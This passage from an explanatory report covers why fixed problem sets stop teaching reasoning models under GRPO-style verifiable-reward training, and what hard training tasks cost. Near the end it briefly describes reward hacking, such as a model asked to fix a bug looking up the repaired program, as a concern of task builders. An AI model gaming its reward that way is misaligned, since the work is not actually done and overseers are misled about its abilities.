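They also found that in checkers and in Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, networks above a certain size became weaker players. Oware players with different training settings reached higher ratings, so the larger networks had not stopped improving because they had reached perfect play. Many lines of play in these games lead to the same few endings, so late positions come up unusually often. The larger networks got better at judging those positions and worse at judging early ones, which matter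 more for winning. Self-play can therefore stall below perfect play because of which positions it visits most.

### One player, or two on the same side

When players share a reward, a better partner makes the task easier. For example, two simulated robots learning to carry a table across a room often drop it at first, and they can learn from the difference between good and bad attempts. Once both are skilled, their success rate p approaches 1, p(1 − p) falls towards zero, and neither gains anything by making the job harder. To keep learning, they need someone to supply a heavier table or a more cluttered room.

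A learner without an opponent can compete with its own past scores. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to packing rectangular items into the smallest possible box. Each solution gets a score of up to 1, depending on how close the box comes to an ideal square or cube. The program keeps its 250 most recent scores and sets a threshold at a percentile of them, such as the 75th. A score above the threshold counts as a win (+1) and a score below it as a loss (−1). A score equal to the threshold is randomly counted as a win or a loss, except that a perfect score always wins.

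The threshold rises as the learner improves. With the threshold at the 50th percentile, the learner wins about half the time, as it would against an equal opponent. At the 75th, it wins about a quarter of the time. With ten items, all three thresholds that Laterre and colleagues tried beat training on the raw scores, and the 75th percentile worked best. With 20 to 50 items, the 50th percentile gave the best final results.

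Ranking scores across different problems adds noise, because a good solution to a hard problem can score lower than a poor solution to an easy one. Laterre and colleagues suggested having the learner attempt the same problem several times. They tried this and saw no benefit, which they attributed to their problems being about equally hard. The group-relative advantage in verifiable-reward training also compares attempts at the same problem.

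Ranked Reward also needs scores that can improve gradually, and a verifier that returns only 1 or 0 does not provide them. A perfect score always counts as a win, so a language model that solved every problem would win every time. If it solved none, every score would tie with the threshold, and chance alone would decide which attempts to reward. Competing with its past scores would therefore teach the model nothing about problems it always or never solves.

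## Why a fixed set of problems stops teaching

In ordinary verifiable-reward training, a model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, and as it improves, more of the problems in a fixed set become ones it always solves. Training can also go wrong while the model still has mistakes to correct. The model can get better at the training problems without getting better at new ones. Its solutions can also become so alike that it stops solving problems it used to solve occasionally.

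### When the update is zero

Most systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, or a variant of it. GRPO divides each group-relative advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

If k of the N rollouts on a problem are correct, the solve rate r̄ is k/N and σ = √(k(N − k))/N. The formula then gives each correct rollout an advantage of √((N − k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(N − k)). If one of eight rollouts is correct, it gets about +2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38.

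When all the rollouts succeed or all of them fail, every reward equals the average, so each rᵢ − r̄ is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the rewards do not change the model.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what happens between these extremes. Let s be the direction in which the parameters must move to make a given rollout more probable. The update for one problem is then

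σ × (average s of the correct rollouts − average s of the wrong ones)

The model moves towards its correct solutions and away from its wrong ones, by an amount proportional to σ. With eight rollouts, σ is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one or seven are, and 0 when all get the same reward. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by σ, so its update is proportional to σ², which equals r̄(1 − r̄). The variance of a game's result in self-play has the same formula, and an equal opponent keeps it near its maximum. A fixed set of problems doesn't get harder as the model improves, so once the model solves a problem more than half the time, each further improvement makes the next update smaller.

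The chance of getting a mixed group also falls. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all N succeed with probability p^N and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

| Chance of success per rollout (p) | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
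| 0.99 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |

Larger groups help, but they use more compute, and no group is large enough if p is exactly 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 rollouts capture 95% of the update a very large group would give when p is 0.5. When p is 0.05, it takes 69 rollouts.

A very low solve rate can be caused by the prompt rather than by the difficulty of the problems. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model solved only 0.08% of its attempts at GSM8K's school-level problems, so about 99.4% of groups of eight attempts contained no success. Many of its responses had the required answer tags with no real answer inside them. A different prompt raised the solve rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups contain both successes and failures.

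Groups with identical rewards can still affect the model. Many training recipes include a KL term, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model that applies whatever the rewards are. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested GRPO on 190 problems that a small mathematics model had solved in either all or none of 512 rollouts. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates, but this term does not help the model solve anything new.

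### How many problems still give a signal

Lu and colleagues pooled about 78,000 problems from four open mathematics collections and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, attempt each one eight times with up to 32,000 tokens per answer. The model always solved 81.5% of the problems and never solved 6.3%, so only 12.2% gave mixed groups. That leaves roughly 9,500 useful problems, which a run at DeepSeek's rate of 32 per step would use up in about 300 steps.

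A weaker model can learn from more of the problems. Bay and Yearick took published solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, and calculated that 56% of groups of eight attempts would contain both correct and incorrect answers. The two collections differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it fits the expectation that a stronger model gets mixed results on fewer problems.

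Training on 862 problems worked better than training on all 6,922 they came from, but that was a small test of whether mixed groups are what matters. Lu and colleagues also ran a larger one, limiting answers to 16,000 tokens. Training on its whole pool of problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average score on eight benchmarks from 61.2% to 62.3%. Training only on the problems that gave mixed groups, with at least one correct answer finished within the limit, raised it to 67.0%.

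Part of that gain probably came from learning to finish within the token limit. When Lu and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens at test time, the model trained on the filtered problems scored 72.0%, below the original model's 75.9%. On 47 harder competition problems, it scored higher than the original at every limit tested, but by only 2.7 points at 32,000 tokens. Filtering clearly made training more efficient under the limit, but the evidence that it improved the model's general mathematical ability is weaker.

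Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, compared training on two sets of problems of equal size. They had a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 attempt each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH 128 times. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. Ordinary training on those 2,147 saturated problems raised its average score on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training on 2,147 problems that it solved about half the time raised the score to 44.0%. The second set came from a harder collection, so its content may have helped too, but ordinary training on the saturated set barely helped at all. Kim and colleagues then recovered a training signal from the saturated set by changing where the model's attempts begin.

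These counts apply only to a particular model under particular conditions, because changing the model or the limit on answer length moves many problems from one category to another. When Lu and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, its average benchmark score rose from 61.2% to 78.9% without any training.

Eight rollouts are also too few to classify a single problem reliably. A problem with a 90% chance of success per attempt has a 43% chance of eight successes in a row, which would classify it as always solved. gpt-oss-120b retried about 1,250 problems that it had failed eight times out of eight, and it solved 9.5% of them at least once. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied how consistently repeated sampling identifies the same hard problems, meaning those with a solve rate of 10% or less. With 8 to 16 rollouts per problem,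 the overlap between selections was only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. They estimated that reaching 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per problem. A census with eight rollouts can still give a fair estimate of how many groups will be mixed in training, because training samples problems in the same way.

### How the signal thins during training

*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard GRPO run on MATH with eight rollouts per problem. The share of steps that produced a group with identical rewards rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in the run. More than 46 million tokens went into such groups over the whole run. Rewards are identical when all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, so the rise alone does not prove that the model was mastering its problems.

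Bay and Yearick simulated the process with 6,000 artificial problems, each with its own success probability. The problems' starting difficulties followed the Big-Math distribution. As the problems were solved one by one during training, the share of groups with identical rewards approached 100%.

A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one can undo progress on another. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) revisited problems that a model had earlier solved in every rollout. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews, or about 21%, the model produced both right and wrong answers. A saturated problem can therefore become useful again, though the model is then relearning something it had already mastered.

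### Improving only on the training problems

Mixed groups give the model something to learn, but what it learns may not carry over to new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the whole set. They tracked its solve rate on those problems and on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 problems from the same source.

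The solve rates on the training problems and on MATH-500 both rose for the first five epochs. After that, the training rate climbed from 68.69% to 77.06%, while the MATH-500 rate stayed near 72%. Over the full run, the problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16.0% of the training weight to 64.3%.

Later updates kept improving the model on the training set but did not help with new problems, so a vanishing gradient cannot explain this plateau. The experiment also used rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting a group average, so even a group of eight correct answers changed the model.

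Memorisation is one possible reason. A model can memorise in a weak sense by picking up habits that suit particular questions, without storing whole solutions. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) reports that in long training runs, rewards suddenly jumped on some hard problems that had resisted training, while performance on the validation problems fell. This could be a sign of stronger memorisation. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run of about 13 epochs in which a program checked proofs about software. Average rewards were lower on the validation tasks than on the training tasks, which is also consistent with overfitting.

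The clearest evidence of memorisation comes from training a model to predict text. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained on the same worked solutions 16 times could predict the solutions' wording almost perfectly. Their loss on validation text rose, but repeating a small set still gave better results than one pass through a larger one. *Forking* (2026) replayed a collection of verifiable mathematics problems as ordinary text, with the answers attached, and the gap between training and validation loss widened.

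Neither experiment used reinforcement learning. A worked solution gives the model a target for every word, whereas a right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information per rollout. Memorisation may therefore be slower in verifiable-reward training, and it is uncertain how much of the plateau on MATH is due to memorisation.

### Losing different ways to solve a problem

A model's accuracy can hold steady while the variety of its answers shrinks. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested for this by giving their model 256 attempts at each problem in two other benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath. The averages over the two were:

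| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Over the last 15 epochs, the model's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rose by 0.4 points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by 4.6 points.

If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 (the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds) is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. More training on that problem can make success more reliable but cannot noticeably raise pass@256. It also makes the model's favoured method for such problems more likely everywhere, including on problems where that method does not work.

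For example, suppose a new problem can be solved only by a method the model rarely uses, and the model's chance of success is 2% per attempt. Its pass@256 is then 99.4%. If training on other problems makes the model use that method a tenth as often, the chance per attempt falls to 0.2% and pass@256 falls to 40%. Pass@1 on this problem drops by less than two points, which a small gain on other problems would hide.

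Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting problems by solve rate and training on one category at a time. When they updated the model only on problems it failed in all eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above its starting level on the harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems with higher solve rates lowered it, and the declines tended to grow with the solve rate. The model could learn from the unsolved problems because each wrong answer received a reward of −1, which made that answer less probable and others more probable. Standard GRPO would have given all of those wrong answers an advantage of zero.

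GRPO also reduces variety, so the signed rewards are not the only cause. In the same experiments, GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 77.5% but lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%.

The fall in pass@256 is a net figure. During ordinary training, the model learned to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 original attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. These experiments used one training set and 7-billion-parameter models, so the size of the effect may differ with other training data or models.

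### Why the hardest problems also teach little

Replacing saturated problems with the hardest ones may not restore learning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* with a 3-billion-parameter model. They removed the MATH problems that remained unsolved after training, sorted the rest by difficulty and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. Rewards rose substantially for the copies trained on easier groups but barely moved for those trained only on harder ones.

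One explanation is *primacy bias*, a network's tendency to keep relying on whatever it learned first. An experiment demonstrated this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Some digits were common in the network's initial training and others were rare. It was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The more uneven the initial training was, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

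For language models, the evidence is less direct. Nguyen and colleagues approximated each trained model by a straight-line extrapolation from its starting point. The approximation was close for models trained by reinforcement learning (a discrepancy of 0.04 to 0.13 on their measure) and poor for two models trained on written solutions (12.7 and 17.9). This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts how a model uses features it already has. If so, models would improve slowly on hard problems that need new features. But hard problems also rarely produce groups with both correct and incorrect attempts, which would slow learning whether or not the model had the right features.

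Chen, He and Zhao tried to remove that second obstacle. For each of three small models, they studied the problems it initially solved less than 10% of the time. Depending on the model, 24% to 47% of these problems never produced a correct rollout during training. Another 17% to 30% produced some, but the model still solved them less than 10% of the time at the end. The researchers then made every update include one correct rollout and seven wrong ones, reusing old successes where necessary. The resistant problems still lagged behind other hard problems.

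Correct answers to these problems often came with incoherent or mistaken reasoning. The updates from these problems also had little in common with those from other problems, so progress on other problems was less likely to help.

Chakma and colleagues repeated the experiment with one of the models and found that rewards on the "unlearnable" problems did rise, at about a third of the rate for other hard problems. Which problems counted as unlearnable also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the results of five runs, with one rule selecting 74 problems and another 228. Some of the apparent difference in the updates came from having fewer correct rollouts to measure. With equal numbers of correct rollouts, similarity was still 1.5 times as high for the easy problems, down from 2.3 times.

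Slow progress on hard problems can still be worthwhile. Nguyen and colleagues trained one copy of a model on hard problems and another on easy ones. After 512 steps, the copy trained on hard problems had a pass@128 of 69.9% on OlympiadBench, compared with 66.4% for the copy trained on easy problems and 68.8% for the original model. On Minerva, training on hard problems lowered pass@128 by about one point, while training on easy problems or the full set lowered it by about five. When the researchers extended the hard-problem run to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 declined because the model lost the ability to solve some easier problems, but it solved a growing share of the problems the original model had never solved.

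## Size, cost and exhaustion of the human-written supply

When a model has learned what it can from one set of problems, its developers can move it to another if someone has written one. Free collections contain hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems, but many are too easy, duplicated or impossible for a program to check. The best-known competitions add only a few dozen a year, and commissioned problems usually cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

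### What competitions produce

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems a year. The AIME has two papers of 15 questions each, and the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, has 12 problems. Together they produce 48 problems a year, enough for 1.5 training steps at DeepSeek's rate of 32 questions per step. The Putnam dates from 1938, the IMO from 1959 and the AIME from 1983, so the three archives hold roughly 2,500 problems, enough for about 80 steps. Fewer are usable, because many IMO and Putnam problems require a proof.

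Smaller contests add much more. Project Numina's *AoPS* collection has 80,661 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website where people discuss contest mathematics. It covers the IMO, the AIME and many national and memorial competitions. If those problems were spread over 40 years, they would average about 2,000 a year, or 63 training steps.

Programming contests produce more problems than the three famous mathematics contests. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces, a website that has held frequent contests since 2010, and 2,504 from AtCoder, a similar site. Codeforces must therefore have published an average of at least 340 problems a year.

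### The main training sets

The largest open collection is NuminaMath. Project Numina describes the first version as more than 860,000 competition problems with solutions, and a later version has about 900,000. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) lists the collection's sources. "Competition" is a loose description, because the three sources of contest problems hold about 185,000, or just over a fifth of the total. The largest source is 276,554 questions from Chinese school exams, and another 153,314 are primary-school word problems that a language model wrote.

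Most developers start from such collections and filter them. Albalak and colleagues combined most of NuminaMath with three smaller sets. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) began with a pool of 2.9 million questions for *DeepMath-103K*. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) covers reasoning models trained on both mathematics and programming. The problems in *DAPO* came from the web and official competition sites, partly by automatic scraping and partly by hand.

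| Training set | Starting pool | Final size | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 88,000 checkable tasks, including 26,000 in mathematics | exams, contests, software bugs, science questions, puzzles |
| DAPO-Math-17K | – | 17,000 | competition sites and the wider web |
| Big-Math | 643,374 | 251,122 | NuminaMath and three smaller sets |
| DeepMath-103K | 2,869,000, plus 8,000 added later | 103,000 | an online mathematics forum, NuminaMath |
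| Skywork-OR1 | 896,000 in mathematics, plus smaller sets | 105,000 in mathematics and 13,700 in programming, before difficulty filtering | NuminaMath, LeetCode and TACO |

DeepSeek's 88,000 problems consist of the mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them machine-made. DeepSeek also used 66,000 general requests, such as creative writing, but other models scored those answers because no program could check them.

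These sizes cannot be added up, because many of the sets draw on the same contests. Zhiwei He and colleagues compared DeepMath-103K with five other open sets, counting two problems as the same if their wording scored as almost identical on a numerical measure of similarity. The other five contained very similar problems, although different teams had assembled them. About 83,000 of the DeepMath problems appeared in none of them. The team expected the usual sources to run out eventually, so it took most of its questions from Math StackExchange, a mathematics help forum, and had a language model rewrite the conversations as problems.

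### What filtering leaves

Albalak and colleagues began with 643,374 problems. Removing duplicates and problems without a clear answer left 463,426. They then looked for formats unsuited to automatic checking or reward, and found 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 87,984 questions with several parts and 40,509 proofs, with some problems counted more than once. After all the filters, 204,112 problems remained, 32% of the original pool. Another 47,010 came from rewording multiple-choice questions so that they no longer listed options.

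Multiple-choice questions are a problem because a model can guess, but DeepSeek used 22,000 of them, with four to eight options each. If a model picks at random from four options, a group of 16 rollouts has a 99% chance of containing both right and wrong answers. The group then looks informative, but the update only reinforces whatever reasoning happened to come before a correct guess.

The filters removed a larger share of the harder problems than of the easier ones. They kept 54% of the machine-written primary-school problems, compared with 22% of NuminaMath's olympiad problems and 19% of the problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum. The primary-school problems make up a third of the finished set.

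Checking the answers can also remove hard problems. For most of the pool, Albalak and colleagues kept a problem only if a smaller Llama model reached the recorded answer at least once in 64 attempts, or a larger one did so in five to eight. A problem that neither model solved might have a wrong recorded answer or might just be difficult. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that the filter probably discarded some of the most difficult problems.

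DeepMath-103K used a stricter test. He and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each problem three times and kept the problem only if all three answers agreed with one another and with the original answer, where there was one. If the model solves a sound problem with probability p on each attempt, the problem passes with probability p³, which is 73% when p is 0.9, 12.5% when p is 0.5 and under 1% when p is 0.2. The test therefore favours problems that DeepSeek-R1 already solves reliably. These can still teach a weaker model, which is how He and colleagues used them, but a model as strong as DeepSeek-R1 would learn much less from them.

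Of the 2,869,000 questions, 95,000 (3.3%) passed every stage, including a filter for difficulty. The process took $138,000 in fees for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 127,000 hours on Nvidia H20 chips, or $1.45 and 1.3 chip-hours for each question that passed. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the total would be about $4 per question, which is very cheap because people had already written the questions for other reasons.

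Skywork's developers measured difficulty directly by giving each model 16 attempts at every mathematics problem and eight at every programming problem. They then removed the problems that the model always or never solved.

| Share of problems | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, always solved | 32.4% | 42.0% |
| Mathematics, never solved | 21.4% | 20.7% |
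| Mathematics, kept | 46.2% | 37.3% |
| Programming, always solved | 24% | 45.4% |
| Programming, never solved | 28% | 17.1% |
| Programming, kept | 48% | 37.6% |

The larger model therefore had about 39,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 programming problems to train on. Its 1,000 training steps drew about 233,000 problems, an average of more than five draws per problem in the filtered set. A much stronger model would have fewer problems to train on. In Lu and colleagues' census of 78,000 problems, gpt-oss-120b gave mixed results on only 12.2%.

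Some of the surviving problems were also defective. One read, in full, "Which number is greater than 0.7", presumably because its answer options had been lost. The models still produced the recorded answer at least once in 16 attempts, so the problem passed the difficulty filter. The Skywork report suggests that the models had trained on similar examples or the answers were easy to guess. Two language models then voted on the quality of every remaining mathematics problem, which removed another 1,000 to 2,000.

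### The price of a new task

AI companies also pay people to write new tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at leading AI companies, newer AI companies and firms that build training tasks. They published the results in early 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare.

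A task may also need an *environment*, the software in which the model acts. A mathematics problem may not need one. Office work might need a replica of a website, which costs about $20,000, or a convincing copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack, which costs about $300,000. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks. If the Slack copy supported 300 tasks, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each.

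Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that tasks sold to a single customer cost four to five times as much as those sold to several. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Spent entirely on tasks, $1 billion would buy 500,000 at $2,000 each or 5 million at $200 each. The amount Anthropic actually spent is uncertain.

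To judge whether these prices are high, it helps to compare them with the cost of using a task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that training would soon use $2,400 of compute per task. They assumed that each rollout would be 500,000 tokens long, that a million tokens were worth $15, and that each training run would make 64 rollouts per task:

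500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per run

Using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. If a company buys 10,000 tasks and spends this much on compute for each, compute comes to $24 million. The overall budget depends on the price per task as follows.

| Price per task | Cost of 10,000 tasks | Total with compute |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2 million | $26 million |
| $2,000 | $20 million | $44 million |
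| $20,000 | $200 million | $224 million |

If the lower two prices are for shared tasks, exclusive rights would raise the cost of the tasks to $8–10 million and $80–100 million. DeepSeek used 32 tasks per step, and at that rate 10,000 tasks would last 313 steps before any repeated. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so avoiding repeats in a run of that length would take about 333,000 tasks, which would cost $67 million to $666 million.

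Erdil and colleagues argue that companies should buy expensive tasks, because a poor task wastes the compute spent on it. Their employer, Mechanize, sells training tasks and would profit if companies agreed. The argument is reasonable, but its conclusion depends on the estimate of compute spent per task. Suppose 30% of $200 tasks are useful, compared with 80% of $2,000 tasks. With $2,400 of compute per task, each useful task costs about $8,700 if the company buys cheap tasks [($200 + $2,400) / 0.3] and $5,500 if it buys expensive ones. With $600 of compute, the cheap tasks cost less per useful task, at about $2,700 against $3,250.

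The lower figure is plausible. Erdil and colleagues took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports using 16, which cuts the estimate to $600. Their figure of 500,000 tokens was a forecast, and the typical length they had seen was about 100,000. They also valued tokens at the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which is probably more than the model costs to run. A company could save more by dropping a useless task after one run instead of five.

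In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one reader argued that an estimate of $10 to $1,000 per hard software task was too low. The estimate assumed 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. The reader thought 10,000 rollouts more likely, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000. That many may make sense for an environment with many tasks, but the model would probably stop learning from a single task much sooner.

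Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per training task for their flagship models. About half a year later, Barber and Denain reported mostly lower prices. They expected the market to look quite different within another year, so their figures may already be out of date.

### Why stronger models need more expensive problems

A task is useful only while the model sometimes fails at it and sometimes succeeds. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a solve rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested discarding a task once the solve rate reached about 70%. As the model improves, it needs harder problems. Fewer people can write these, each one takes longer to write and check, and more of them are faulty.

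The cost of a usable problem can be written as

hourly pay × (hours to write + hours to check) / share that prove usable

As an invented example, suppose a contest question takes two hours to write and one to check, the experts earn $50 an hour, and half of the questions prove usable. Each usable question then costs $300. If a research-level problem takes 15 hours to write and 10 to check, the experts earn $100 an hour, and only a third prove usable, each usable problem costs $7,500. The cost rises 25-fold although hourly pay only doubles, because the changes in hours, pay and usable share multiply.

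Checking a task is especially difficult when the model never solves it. One founder told Barber and Denain that a solve rate of zero might mean the task is impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. That person needs nearly as much expertise as the task's writer and may have to spend days on the problem.

As a model improves, faulty problems also make up a growing share of those it fails to solve. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 problems have a wrong answer on file. A model that solves half of the other 950 leaves 525 apparently unsolved, of which about 10% are faulty. A model that solves 95% of the 950 leaves about 98, of which 51% are faulty, so somebody looking for hard problems among the failures would find about as many faulty problems as hard ones.

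Still other problems have no known answer. People can write them cheaply, but an ordinary verifier has no reference answer to compare a solution with.

### FrontierMath, from 2024 to 2026

FrontierMath shows how quickly models can learn to solve problems at the difficult end of this range. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced it in November 2024 as a test of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Although it is not a training set, its problems, like training problems, must be difficult and have answers that a program can check.

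According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems and owns them. One outside estimate, based partly on job advertisements, put the funding at $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems and payments of $300 to $1,000 for each. At those rates, the writers' fees for 300 problems would be $90,000 to $300,000, not including the cost of management, review and later corrections.

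Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of exceptionally difficult research-level problems. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had solved six of the 48 unpublished problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a score of 38% for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, which could have given its models an advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the 20 problems that Epoch had kept from OpenAI, compared with 25% of the other 28.

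By then, many of the failures may have been due to errors in the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the collection, all of which mathematicians had written and vetted. Epoch released the revised version in June. The final count, given in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, was 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

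In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the corrected Tier 4, which matches solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI models had by then solved every problem at least once and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The best score had been about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025.

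Part of the rise from 38% to 98% came from correcting the problems, since a model got no credit for a correct answer when the answer on file was wrong. But at least 60% of the original Tier 4 had no known errors, and models went from solving almost none of the tier to nearly all of it in 14 months. A training set of the same difficulty would have lost most of its value for training the strongest models over the same period.

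Epoch AI has since turned to problems that mathematicians have not solved. Its *FrontierMath* notes that these problems take a lot of work to prepare and that every solution leaves one fewer in the set. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check the answers, partly to pay for more problems.

### Experts or quality control?

People who sell training tasks do not usually complain of a shortage of experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that managing them and checking their work is. Another said revenue was limited only by how quickly the company could produce good enough tasks. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies said it was hard to motivate contractors, keep them from having a language model write the tasks, and confirm that somebody had checked the results.

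Checking a task involves more than checking its answer. The people interviewed were most concerned about *reward hacking*, in which a model gets the reward without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up the repaired version of the program. Writers often need many rounds of revision to prevent this. One researcher also complained that many replica websites have too many bugs to be useful.

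This is credible evidence for the kinds of work the interviewees knew best. Demand was growing fastest for office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and for more realistic software work. Millions of people can do those jobs, so a better-managed company could probably produce many more such tasks without any new source of expertise.

Money is also unlikely to be the main limit. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on compute for research and development in 2026. Anthropic is the smaller company, but the largest developers could still spend several times as much on tasks if they could find enough good ones. One interviewee thought mathematics might be a shrinking share of this market, and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but teach skills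 that transfer less well to other work. If demand is falling, a shortage of new mathematics problems may partly reflect what companies have chosen to buy.

For research-level mathematics, however, quality control is hard to separate from the scarcity of experts. FrontierMath's organisers found enough mathematicians to write hundreds of problems, which supports the view that writers were available. But 42% of the problems contained errors, so they also needed careful checking, and the people best able to do that were other mathematicians of the same kind. Better quality control would have meant paying for more of their time.

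AI can do some of this work, as it did in Epoch's review. It can spot an ambiguous question or an error in a written solution even when it can't solve the problem itself. But the surest way to confirm an answer is to solve the problem independently. A model that can reliably solve a problem can check it for weaker models but has little left to learn from it. The strongest models therefore still depend on human experts for their hardest problems, at least when the training method requires a reference answer.

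## Getting more learning from the problems that exist

New hard problems are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways for models to learn more from existing ones. They can skip problems the model currently learns nothing from, start the model partway through a solution, allow longer answers, or train on the same problems again.

### Skipping problems that teach nothing

The best-known method is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* introduced. The program draws problems and has the model attempt each one 16 times. It discards problems whose 16 answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing until it has a full batch of 512 problems with mixed results. Then it updates the model. Without this step, fewer problems contribute to each update as the model improves, which makes the updates noisier.

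DAPO added five changes to ordinary GRPO, one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and gave the largest gain, raising a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, though the gain might have been different without the other four changes. For mathematics, the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends dynamic sampling above DAPO's other ideas.

The model still has to generate the groups that the program discards. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating 3 to 9 times more samples per batch. This extra generation increases as the model gets stronger. With gpt-oss-120b and Lu and colleagues' pool, the program would have to draw about 4,200 problems to fill a batch of 512, and it would use up all the useful problems in 19 steps.

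DAPO's total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps and the longest answers largely determined how long each step took. To reduce waste, Confucius3-Math saves surplus mixed groups for the next batch, and *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) fills gaps by repeating mixed groups from the current batch, starting with those that have the highest solve rates.

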